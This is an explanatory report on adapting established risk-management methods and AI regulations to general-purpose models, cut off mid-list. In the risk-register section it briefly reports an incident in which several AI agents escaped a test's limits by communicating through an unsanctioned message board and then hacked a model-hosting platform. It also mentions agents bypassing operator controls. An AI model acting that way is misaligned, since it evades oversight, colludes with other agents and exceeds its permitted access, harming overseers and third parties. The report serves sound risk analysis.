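# Risk management for general-purpose AI: adapting enterprise and government methods to dual-use systems

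## What risk management is, and what general-purpose AI changes

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong, judging how much it matters, and deciding in advance what to do about it. Airlines, banks, nuclear operators and government departments all follow much the same steps, though they use different terms for them. The most general account of those steps is *Risk management* (2018), a standard usually cited as ISO 31000. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, wrote it for organisations of any kind and size. The standard is guidance, and ISO does not let companies use it for certification.

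Developers of general-purpose AI models need to know how far these methods apply to their products. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants, is trained on large amounts of data and can do many kinds of tasks, with no single intended use. Some of these models' abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a model that can find a flaw in software can help both an engineer who wants to repair it and a criminal who wants to break in through it.

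### The cycle, applied to a warehouse fire

In a made-up example, a wholesaler keeps all its stock in one warehouse. Under ISO 31000, it starts by defining scope, context and criteria. The scope is the building, its contents and the orders that depend on them. The context includes old wiring and a fire station ten minutes away. The criteria are the company's rules for judging its results. It should write them down before it has any results, because managers who already face a risk will find almost any estimate of it acceptable. The wholesaler decides to accept at most a 1-in-500 chance per year of a fire that destroys the building.

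The next step is to identify the risks. The UK government's guidance for its own departments, *The Orange Book Management of Risk* (updated in 2025), draws on ISO 31000 and recommends stating each risk as a cause, an event and a consequence. In the wholesaler's case, the cause is a faulty forklift charger, the event is a fire that spreads through the racking, and the consequence is three months without deliveries. "We might lose customers" would be a poor entry because it names only a symptom, which many different events could produce. The guidance also has departments list sources of risk outside their control, which for the wholesaler would include an arsonist or a careless neighbour.

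Analysis means estimating the size of the risk. The company looks at fire records for similar buildings, pays for an inspection, and concludes that there is a 1-in-100 chance each year of a destructive fire that would cost £10 million. This is the inherent risk, the risk before safeguards. The average loss is therefore £100,000 a year, but the company will lose nothing in nearly every year, and a single fire may bankrupt it.

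In the evaluation step, the wholesaler compares the estimate with its criteria and finds that the risk is five times the level they allow. Under the UK guidance, the wholesaler can avoid the risk by giving up the activity, retain it knowingly, take on more of it to pursue an opportunity, change its likelihood or consequences, or share it with someone else by contract.

To treat the risk, the wholesaler insures its stock and installs sprinklers, which its engineer expects to stop nine in ten such fires before they destroy the building. The chance of a destructive fire falls to 1 in 1,000. This residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, meets the criterion. The company also names a person responsible for the sprinklers and chooses an indicator that they still work, such as the result of a monthly pressure test. ISO warns in its definition of a control that controls do not always have the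 effect people assume. Controls can also create new risks. For example, a leaking sprinkler can ruin stock.

Monitoring keeps the estimate up to date. If the wholesaler starts to store lithium batteries, the 1 in 1,000 figure no longer applies and the company has to repeat the process. At every step, the company also consults the people affected and keeps records. These practices are not unique to ISO. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Raz and Hillson that found five steps common to most industries: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring.

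### Whose risk it is

The wholesaler's insurance policy pays for burnt stock, but it does not make a fire less likely and does nothing for the night guard or the family next door. Whether buying it counts as managing the risk depends on what "risk" means, and two traditions define the word differently.

Enterprise risk management is the organisation-wide process by which a company finds, rates, treats and reviews risks to its own objectives. The best-known framework is *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO describes the purpose as "managing risk in creating, preserving, and realizing value", and organises the work into five components and twenty principles, from board oversight to reporting. Under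 the framework, a company identifies the risks that affect its strategy and business objectives. ISO 31000 similarly defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good, so the chance that a product sells far better than planned counts as a risk.

Safety engineering defines risk in terms of harm. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, for people who write product standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the probability of that harm combined with its severity. The definition does not include potential gains or mention the organisation. Guide 51 bases the tolerable level of risk on the "current values of society". It ranks inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for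 users, because guards can fail and people may not read instructions. The ranking does not include insurance. For the warehouse, it would mean storing less flammable goods before fitting sprinklers, and fitting sprinklers before putting up signs.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems. It takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content. It also drops risk transfer and risk acceptance from the list of treatments, on the ground that neither reduces harm.

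The choice matters most when the harm would fall on outsiders. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws. If criminals use the model to break into a hospital's systems, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, even though they had no contract with the developer. The developer itself may face lawsuits, lose customers and damage its reputation, or it may lose nothing if nobody traces the attack to the model. It also cannot lose more than it owns, so once a disaster would cost it everything, any further harm adds nothing to the enterprise risk.

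The two traditions also differ on when to stop reducing risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a technique called risk bearing capacity, which estimates how much risk an organisation can take on without endangering its stability or long-term goals. Safety practitioners more often aim to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable. If risk bearing capacity set the limit, a rich developer could expose strangers to more danger than a poor one, simply because it would survive the consequences.

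Enterprise risk management allows an organisation to make public safety one of its objectives. The UK government does so, and its guidance gives departments a duty to reduce risks to the public to a tolerable level. COSO wants a company's strategy to fit its mission and core values. But a company that adopts public safety as an objective protects outsiders only as far as its management chooses, and management will weigh their safety against growth. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators, not developers, should set the acceptable level of risk through democratic processes, as aviation regulators do for aircraft. ISO may be moving a little in this direction. Comments on a draft third edition of its *Risk management* standard closed in March 2026, and the committee for the standard now has a group on "societal risk management".

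### What changes with a general-purpose model

Under Guide 51, a manufacturer starts with a product's intended use and then works out its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to start from, so the range of possible misuse is large, and what the model can do depends on how users phrase their requests and which tools and systems they connect. Ziosi and colleagues judge that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Guide 51's examples of users with predictable behaviour are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who may handle a product wrongly. Anticipating their mistakes is a different problem from anticipating skilful misuse by criminals.

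Dual-use capability also makes Guide 51's ranking of remedies harder to follow. Inherently safe design removes the hazard from the product, but in the flaw-finding model the hazard and the benefit are the same ability, so removing one removes the other. The developer therefore relies on guards and instructions, which Guide 51 ranks lower.

Another difference is that developers learn what a model can do by testing it after it is trained. The engineers of a power saw know what the blade will do because they chose it, whereas the developers of a model choose its data, size and training method and then test the result to see which abilities it has. The tests can miss some abilities because testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in wording can also shift the results. Campos and colleagues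 give an example of a new ability that invalidates a risk assessment. An assessment of biological risk might assume that the danger lies in what a model learned during training. Once a model can take in very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge, and the assessment has to be redone. They recommend open-ended testing, by the developer and by outsiders, that is not restricted to a list of expected dangers. Late discovery makes planning harder, but they point out that most of the preparatory work, including modelling how harm could come about, can be done before the model is finished.

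The wholesaler controls access to its warehouse, but a developer often has much less control over where its model ends up. A deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use, may train it further for a new purpose and build it into a product that a third company sells. According to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no standard way to list these dependencies or decide who is responsible for what, so the parties can miss risks where their systems connect. Many harms emerge only once the systems are combined, long after the developer has finished its assessment.

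The wholesaler could base the 1-in-100 estimate on records of many fires in many similar buildings. The worst harms that people fear from AI have little or no such record. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that they consist largely of voluntary reports and favour events that attracted attention over the most probable or the most severe. Engineers can estimate how often sprinklers fail from a long record of occasional failures, whereas some AI safeguards have no sustained record of use in real conditions. An estimate of residual risk depends on both the danger and the safeguards, so it is less reliable for AI than for the warehouse.

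Finally, some of the harm might be irreversible. A cycle of assessment, treatment and monitoring relies on learning from mistakes. The wholesaler, for example, can rebuild and fit better wiring. Campos and colleagues cite expert warnings that range from cyberattacks through chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to human extinction. The most extreme of these warnings are not backed by a record of past events. But any irreversible harm, even a less extreme one, has to be dealt with before it happens, without the evidence that monitoring would later provide.

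### Where AI safety practice and established methods part

Most AI standards predate general-purpose systems. Without waiting for updated standards, several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their models. Ziosi and colleagues' central finding is that emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation) and recorded what remains unresolved and who is best placed to resolve it. They list 39 open problems and sort all but one into three kinds.

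| Kind of open problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers do not agree on an answer | 8 | How to keep tests of a model's abilities valid and repeatable as models improve |
| AI practice and established frameworks do not fit together | 18 | How to tie the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms |
| People agree on what to do, but organisations do it poorly or not at all | 12 | How to get developers to take foreseeable misuse into account when they define a model's uses |

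Sorting them this way is useful because each kind needs a different response. More experiments will help where scientists disagree, but not where a developer already knows what it should do and has no incentive to do it.

In the largest group, a poor fit can come from either AI practice or the older method. Sometimes practice has drifted from a sound method. Established safety industries judge a system by the probability and severity of harm, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards. These thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk and leave out who wants to attack and how well the targets can defend themselves. In other cases the older method itself fits poorly. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a system with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" and look for departures from the design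 intent. This works for a chemical plant, but it is much less clear what would count as a departure in a model whose makers intended it for almost anything.

Evaluation has four entries and analysis eleven, but this does not show that evaluation has fewer problems. Ziosi and colleagues offer the list as illustrative, and they warn that researchers may not have explored a stage with few entries enough to describe its problems.

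Campos and colleagues had reached a similar verdict a year earlier. They found that developers' safety frameworks generally did not build on the risk management literature or refer to it. The frameworks also lacked a defined limit on acceptable risk, any quantitative or semi-quantitative assessment, and a systematic way of identifying risks. The two papers share an author, Henry Papadatos, so their findings are not independent. Campos and colleagues worry most about the missing limit. Without one, risk can rise as models grow more capable and safeguards become less adequate, and the developer's own policy never requires it to stop.

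## Choosing a framework and setting its scope

A company that wants to manage AI risk can start from an existing framework, since standards bodies and governments have already adapted the usual risk management cycle to AI. The frameworks and laws differ in which harms they cover, whether they address a model's developer or its deployers, and what happens to a company that ignores them. After choosing a framework, the company has to decide what its own assessment will cover. Both decisions come early, and a harm they leave out may never be examined in the later steps.

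### General frameworks for any AI system

The best-known American framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It sorts the work into four functions. "Govern" covers the whole organisation, including its policies and division of responsibility. The other three apply to a particular AI system. "Map" means establishing what the system is for and what could go wrong, "measure" means testing for those risks and tracking them, and "manage" means ranking them and acting on them. The framework also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security, privacy and fairness, which helps a company consider risks other than accidents. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

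In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile for systems that produce text, images and other content. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, counts twelve categories of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. The categories range from false statements that a model presents as fact to assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST focused on risks it had evidence for at the time, because it judged the science of measuring AI too immature to estimate speculative ones. The profile is therefore more useful for familiar problems, such as leaks of personal data, than for severe harms that have never happened.

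NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes version 1.0 as under revision. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A company that relies on the current version for any of these topics should copy the relevant parts into its own policy.

ISO and IEC published two AI standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system. A company that adopts it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, and audit itself. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process in place, but it does not show that any particular model is safe. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI, and companies cannot be certified against either of those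 two standards.

### NIST's draft on deliberate misuse

Unlike these documents, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) focuses on people who set out to do harm with a general-purpose model. This draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, is usually cited as NIST AI 800-1. It has seven objectives and, for each, suggests practices and the records that would show whether a developer followed them.

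| Objective | What the developer does | Records that show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify misuse | Before training, forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use, lists who might misuse them and how, and estimates the likelihood and impact of each misuse | The list, the reasons for thinking it complete, and a comparison of past predictions with what happened |
| 2. Plan | Matches each expected ability to safeguards and sets aside time and money for them | The argument that the safeguards are adequate, and the steps to take if tests show otherwise |
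| 3. Prevent theft | Protects the model against outside attackers and its own staff | Results of attempts to break in, and a summary of security measures |
| 4. Measure | Tests dangerous abilities and has a "red team", testers who act as attackers, try to get round the safeguards | Methods detailed enough to repeat, and the red team's skills, time and access |
| 5. Mitigate | Adds safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and changes or delays the release if it is too high | The basis for deciding that the risk was acceptable |
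| 6. Monitor and respond | Watches for misuse, prepares for incidents and protects outside researchers who report weaknesses | The response plan and the policies for reporters |
| 7. Disclose | Publishes regular reports and shares incidents with others | The reports themselves |

The draft is more demanding than its headings suggest. Under Objective 3, a developer whose safety case depends on keeping a model secret should go ahead only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises. Under Objective 4, evaluators should push the model to its best performance and allow for attackers with more time or money than the evaluators have. Objective 5 recommends a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk expected in real use, because attackers keep learning after release.

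The draft also limits its scope to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, and leaves out accidents. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, objected that the draft gives developers no help in preventing bias or unlawful discrimination. A developer that followed all seven objectives would still need another framework for those harms.

The draft is also unclear about which models it covers. Its definition includes models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their 2024 comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the size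 requirement. They thought few if any posed serious risks, but warned that cautious companies might disagree because NIST had not explained what counts as high performance. They proposed that NIST name some models that are clearly covered, such as any trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and ask less of developers of weaker models. The second draft keeps the definition but allows practices to vary with a developer's size and resources.

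NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* set a deadline of 15 March 2025 for comments, and there has been no sign since then of a final version or a withdrawal. The draft lost part of its legal basis when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its definition of dual-use foundation models, five days after this second draft appeared. The institute within NIST that wrote it has since changed its name twice, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after a September 2026 order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". A developer can still use the draft as a checklist, but should cite it as a draft.

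### Laws on the most capable models

Binding rules apply to far fewer companies. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), every developer, or "provider", that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

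The Act states those extra duties briefly, and the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. A company that signs the chapter writes a framework, identifies and analyses systemic risks, and judges them against acceptance criteria set in advance. It then applies safeguards and security measures, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It also assigns responsibility for each risk within the company. The company must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, still has the Act's duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

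California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, explain how it takes account of national and international standards, and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies largely write their own rules under SB 53, but breaking them is illegal, so a voluntary document such as NIST's can become legally binding on a developer that includes it in its published framework.

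New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

All of these rules are under pressure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. A month later President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The table gives the three laws' terms as of early 2026, and a company should check the current texts before relying on them.

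| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | Nobody | Voluntary; NIST is revising the framework | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that seek a certificate or promise compliance in a contract | Published 2023 | Loss of the certificate, or a contract claim |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Nobody | Published 2023 as guidance | None |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Nobody | Second draft, January 2025 | None |
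| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers that offer models in the EU | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission's power to fine was set to begin in August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Providers that sign | Voluntary | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California SB 53 | Developers above the computing threshold | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
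| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

### Drawing the boundary

A scope statement lists what the assessment covers, what it leaves out, and who is responsible for the parts left out. It starts with the company's role, because the company's duties depend on that role. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation is expected to determine whether it produces, provides or uses an AI system, and one company may do all three. A deployer can also become a developer by training a model further. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that does this to someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold makes the law easier to apply, but it is a poor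 guide to danger because much less training can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

The company also has to choose between assessing the model alone and assessing the whole system around it. A model that can only describe a software flaw poses a different risk once someone connects it to tools that scan networks and run code. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. The measured risk can be higher or lower from one test to the next, because tools add abilities and filters block some uses.

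An organization also has to decide when the assessment starts. If it starts at public release, it misses the earlier months, when staff use the model, thieves may try to steal it, and test versions may act in unintended ways. American agencies have begun to treat this period as a source of incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the three agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents during training and evaluation, including those in which an AI agent bypasses its operator's controls.

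The scope of a risk assessment should include foreseeable misuse, as it does in ordinary product safety. Developers also have to decide how finely to divide that misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that a criminal group and a state might make different use of the same ability to find flaws, so a developer should assess them separately.

Finally, the company should list the people who could be harmed, including those who never use the product. ISO/IEC 23894 lists suppliers, affected communities and society at large alongside customers. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks often recommend involving these groups but offer few systematic ways to do it. A long list of stakeholders is therefore weak evidence of good scoping unless the company can show something it changed in response to them.

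### A bank that buys a model

Suppose a bank buys access to a general-purpose model and uses it to answer customers' questions. The bank, as the deployer, did not choose the training data and probably cannot inspect the model, so an assessment of the model alone would rest almost entirely on the seller's claims. But the bank can test its own service, which consists of the model with the bank's instructions, the customer records the model can read, and the staff who take over difficult conversations.

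The likely harms are ordinary ones, such as misstating a fee, revealing one customer's data to another, or giving worse answers to people who write in imperfect English. Misuse is also in scope, since a fraudster may try to persuade the system to change an account. The bank's service gives an attacker nothing that the seller's own product would not, so the bank can reasonably leave out weapons development if it records this reason.

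The bank can use a voluntary framework, produced in February 2026 by a partnership led by the US Treasury, as a ready-made list of controls. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes 230 controls, arranged under NIST's four functions, and a questionnaire for judging how far a firm has adopted AI. One control is to evaluate outside suppliers on security, privacy, due diligence and contract terms. The bank should use the contract to get information it cannot get by testing, above all notice before the seller changes the model. Without that notice, the bank may rely on test results for a model that is no longer running.

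Bank supervisors have an older approach to models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set it out in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. They expected banks to keep an inventory of models, have people independent of the builders challenge each one, and monitor its results. They also expected banks to check the models they bought and to have a plan in case the seller stopped supporting them. If the seller kept a model's workings secret, the bank was to rely more on testing outcomes.

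Much of this carries over to a chatbot, but the definition does not fit well. A reply to a customer is not a quantitative estimate, and there is no later event, such as a default, to score it against. The bank should ask its supervisor which version of the guidance now applies and whether it covers generative models. Even if the guidance does not cover them, the bank has to validate the service, because consumer protection and privacy laws apply whatever produces the answers.

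A sensible scope statement would cover the customer-service system and exclude lending decisions. It would also list the changes that would reopen the assessment, such as a new model version, access to more records, or a proposal to let the system recommend loans. Recommending loans would change the bank's legal position in Europe, where the AI Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

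### The developer of the flaw-finding model

The developer in the invented example needs a wider boundary because it controls the training, safeguards and release terms, and nobody further down the chain can make up for its failure to test for a dangerous ability. AI 800-1 is the closest match to the developer's main problem and includes an appendix on cyber misuse. NIST's general framework or ISO/IEC 42001 can cover the rest. The EU and California laws apply only if the company and its model meet their conditions, so the developer should record its total training compute, revenue and markets before concluding that they do not apply.

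The risk assessment should cover the model with and without safeguards, and with the tools a capable attacker would add. It should begin when the model first shows a dangerous ability, which may be well before release. From that point, an employee could misuse the model, and a thief who copied it could run it without monitoring.

Most of those at risk have no connection to the developer. They include hospitals that run vulnerable software and the volunteers who maintain it, who might receive more reports of flaws than they can repair. Accidents are also in scope, such as a security team crashing a live system while testing with the model. AI 800-1 would not cover that accident, so the developer has to add it from another framework.

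The developer cannot assess every product that others will build on its model, but it can say so openly, tell deployers what it tested, and specify which safeguards they must keep. If it plans to publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone could then copy and run), the assessment must also cover what others might do with the model after removing its safeguards, because nobody can reliably recall published weights.

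### How scoping goes wrong

Ziosi and colleagues trace some failures to the standards themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 mainly address narrow AI (systems built for one job), and under standards of this kind organisations settle scope and objectives early and refine them later. That works for a system that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model may turn out to have abilities that nobody considered when the company wrote its objectives, and by then the budget and test plan may be fixed. A scope document that has not been revised after a major upgrade is a warning sign.

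A risk can also go unmanaged when each company assumes the other is handling it. The bank may assume that the seller's filters stop customers from extracting private data, while the seller assumes that the bank limits which records the model can reach. Each has a reasonable assessment of its own part, but nobody has tested the two together. Some governments and researchers have proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and software that go into a product. Such a list would show the bank what it depends on, but it would not settle who must test the parts together, so the contract has to name someone.

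Finally, a company may choose a classification because it carries lighter duties. Under the AI Act, a provider can conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task. A lender could therefore describe software that ranks loan applicants as a tool for sorting paperwork. Where thresholds are based on computing power or revenue, a developer can stay just below them or count its training runs separately. Ziosi and colleagues add that general-purpose systems are especially hard to classify, because one model can belong in several categories and countries define the categories differently. An auditor can look for self-serving classifications by comparing the system's description in the compliance file with the one in the sales brochure, and by asking whether the company would have scoped the work the same way if every category carried the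 same duties.

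## Building the risk register, in a company and in a government

Once a company has set its scope, it needs a risk register, which is a maintained list of the risks within that scope. Each risk has an owner, a rating, controls and a review date. Many companies keep their register in a spreadsheet. The format matters less than what people write in the register and whether anyone reads it before making a decision such as releasing a model.

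### The fields of an entry

A usable entry has ten fields: source, event, who is harmed, assumptions, inherent rating, controls, residual rating, owner, indicator and review date.

The source is whatever could give rise to the harm. Some sources are dangerous by nature, such as high voltage. Others are harmless in themselves, such as unclear decision authority and poor data, which are examples from Ziosi and colleagues. Naming the source shows the company where it could step in. The event is something that either happens or does not, so people can estimate its chance beforehand and agree afterwards on whether it occurred. "A criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's systems" is specific enough for that, but "AI misuse" is too vague. The company needs a separate field for who is harmed because otherwise it will tend to record only its own losses.

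The assumptions are the conditions under which the rating holds, for instance that only staff can reach a system. If one of them changes, someone has to rate the risk again. The register should show the inherent rating, the controls and the residual rating together, because a large gap between the two ratings means that the company relies heavily on its controls and should test them thoroughly.

The owner should be one person with the authority to change or stop the product. The indicator can be a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how high the risk is, or a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. Someone should look at the entry again on the review date even if nothing seems to have changed.

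Ziosi and colleagues add that the register as a whole should record its scope, the methods used to find the risks, and each change. An auditor can then work out why a risk is missing.

Many organisations rate risks by multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies that buy, build or use AI, includes a workbook for this, where teams score each from 1 to 5. The method is simple, but it has faults that matter most for severe and uncertain risks.

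### Finding the entries

The quickest way to start a risk register is from an existing list. The best known is the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 published frameworks. It classifies risks by whether humans or AI systems cause them, whether they are deliberate or accidental, and whether they arise before or after deployment. It also sorts them by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 23 subdomains. A company can go through the subdomains and, for each, write down either an entry or a reason why the risk does not apply.

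Other lists are narrower, such as MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues the tactics that attackers use against AI systems. Koessler and Schuett, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, warn that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness. The MIT repository can contain only risks that somebody has already written about.

Engineers also have methods for examining a particular system. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guidewords such as "more" to what the system is intended to do. Suppose a company's staff chatbot searches internal documents and is meant to show each employee only the files they may open. Applying "more" points to a data leak, in which an employee sees more files than they should. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the system's parts and asks how each could fail, why, with what effect, and what would catch the failure.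 For instance, the chatbot's search index might still hold files that the company deleted last week.

These two methods would reveal much less about the flaw-finding model, because every part of it works properly when a criminal uses it. Starting from the harm and reasoning backwards helps more. In a fishbone diagram, the team writes the harm, such as a hospital whose systems are down, at the head and draws the possible causes as bones. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett recommend this method where uncertainty is high, but not where causes reinforce one another, as in a race between competing developers.

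A company can also ask experts, for example through a Delphi study, in which they answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. That result does not help a company rank the risks, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check it against. The experts also judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. In a developer's register, the people listed under "who is harmed" will therefore often be people the risk's owner does not know. Experts who only rate an existing list will not add the risks it omits, so a company should ask its own experts to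 propose risks before showing them anyone else's.

Open-ended testing is the main way to find risks that nobody has thought of. Testers record any behaviour that the register doesn't cover, and someone then has to add an entry or correct an assumption. Testing can also create risks. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the UK's minister for AI, refers to an incident in July 2026 in which several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. A register that listed only risks from released products would not have covered this incident. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks focus on what models can do and tend to do, and are less systematic about the tools, access and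 settings that people give them.

Finally, the company has to list foreseeable misuse. It can do this by combining each dangerous ability with the people who might want it and the targets they might choose. For the flaw-finding model, the people could include a gang that wants a ransom, a state that wants secrets, and a security tester who goes beyond what a client has permitted. The targets could be hospitals, banks or small open-source projects. This produces dozens of combinations, but the team can merge those that share the same controls and have a similar likelihood. The UK toolkit's questions help less here because its security category covers whether AI makes the organisation itself easier to attack, and a developer also has to consider attacks on others.

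### A leaking chatbot and a flaw-finding model

The table gives one entry for the staff chatbot and one for the flaw-finding model. Both entries and all the ratings are invented. The chatbot's scores use the UK toolkit's scales and cover one year.

| Field | Data leak through a staff chatbot | Misuse of the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The chatbot searches shared folders, and some have the wrong access settings | The model can find unknown flaws in widely used software |
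| Event | An employee asks a routine question and sees a colleague's medical record | Criminals find a flaw in hospital software with the model's help and shut down a hospital's systems |
| Who is harmed | The colleague; the company, through a fine or claim | Patients and the hospital; possibly the developer |
| Assumptions | Only staff can use the chatbot, and it cannot send email | Nobody steals the model, and criminals have no other tool that is as good |
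| Inherent rating | Likelihood 4, impact 3, score 12 | Impact 5, likelihood unknown |
| Controls | The chatbot checks the employee's access rights; personnel folders are off limits | The model refuses requests to attack systems; staff vet customers and watch for misuse |
| Residual rating | Likelihood 2, impact 3, score 6 | Impact 5, likelihood lower by an unknown amount |
| Owner | Head of information security | The executive who can stop the release |
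| Indicator | Share of sampled replies that contain a file the employee could not open | Number of blocked requests and banned accounts |
| Review date | Every three months, and when the chatbot gains a new source of documents | Before release, after each update, and when a rival releases a similar model |

The company with the chatbot can fill in every field of its risk register from its own records and tests, but the developer cannot, and several fields in the developer's register no longer serve their purpose.

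The UK toolkit's example impact scale has columns for harm to the business, its staff, its service users and its reputation. If a developer used this scale, the closure of a hospital outside these groups would count only as bad publicity, and only if somebody connected it to the developer. The scale also stops too low. Its top level, "catastrophic", starts at a loss of more than £1 million or more than 24 hours of downtime, so a two-day website failure and the closure of several hospitals would both score 5. That is workable for a department rating its own projects, but a developer needs levels for much larger harm and needs to count the harm to everyone.

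The likelihood depends on how many criminals try, how skilled they are, whether another tool would work as well for them, and whether the hospital has updated its software. Criminals also adapt, so when the developer blocks one approach they will look for another. While a year of chatbot logs is a fair guide to next year's leaks, blocked requests are a much weaker guide to next year's attacks. Writing "unknown" and listing the tests or information that would narrow it down is better than entering a 3 because it is in the middle of the scale.

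The row also has no place for the benefit to defenders, such as the hospital's own engineers. If the register omits this benefit, refusing every question about software security looks like the best control, even though defenders would lose help. The product team will then raise the benefit in another meeting, where nobody has the risk entry in front of them. The developer can add a field for who benefits, and note beside each control how much of that benefit it would remove. The developer should not subtract the benefit rating from the risk rating, because the patients who bear the risk may not be the customers who gain.

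The executive who owns the risk can delay the release or limit access to the model but cannot repair the hospital's software, so the entry should also name the outsiders who would have to act, such as the software's maintainers. The indicator, the number of blocked requests, can rise because more criminals are trying or because the filters have improved, and it would not include requests to a stolen copy of the model. The developer therefore also needs outside evidence, such as reports from hospitals and security firms.

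### Deciding which risks to track closely

A long register can hold hundreds of rows, and a developer cannot build special tests and safeguards for all of them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria for choosing. OpenAI gives priority to a capability if the risk it creates is:

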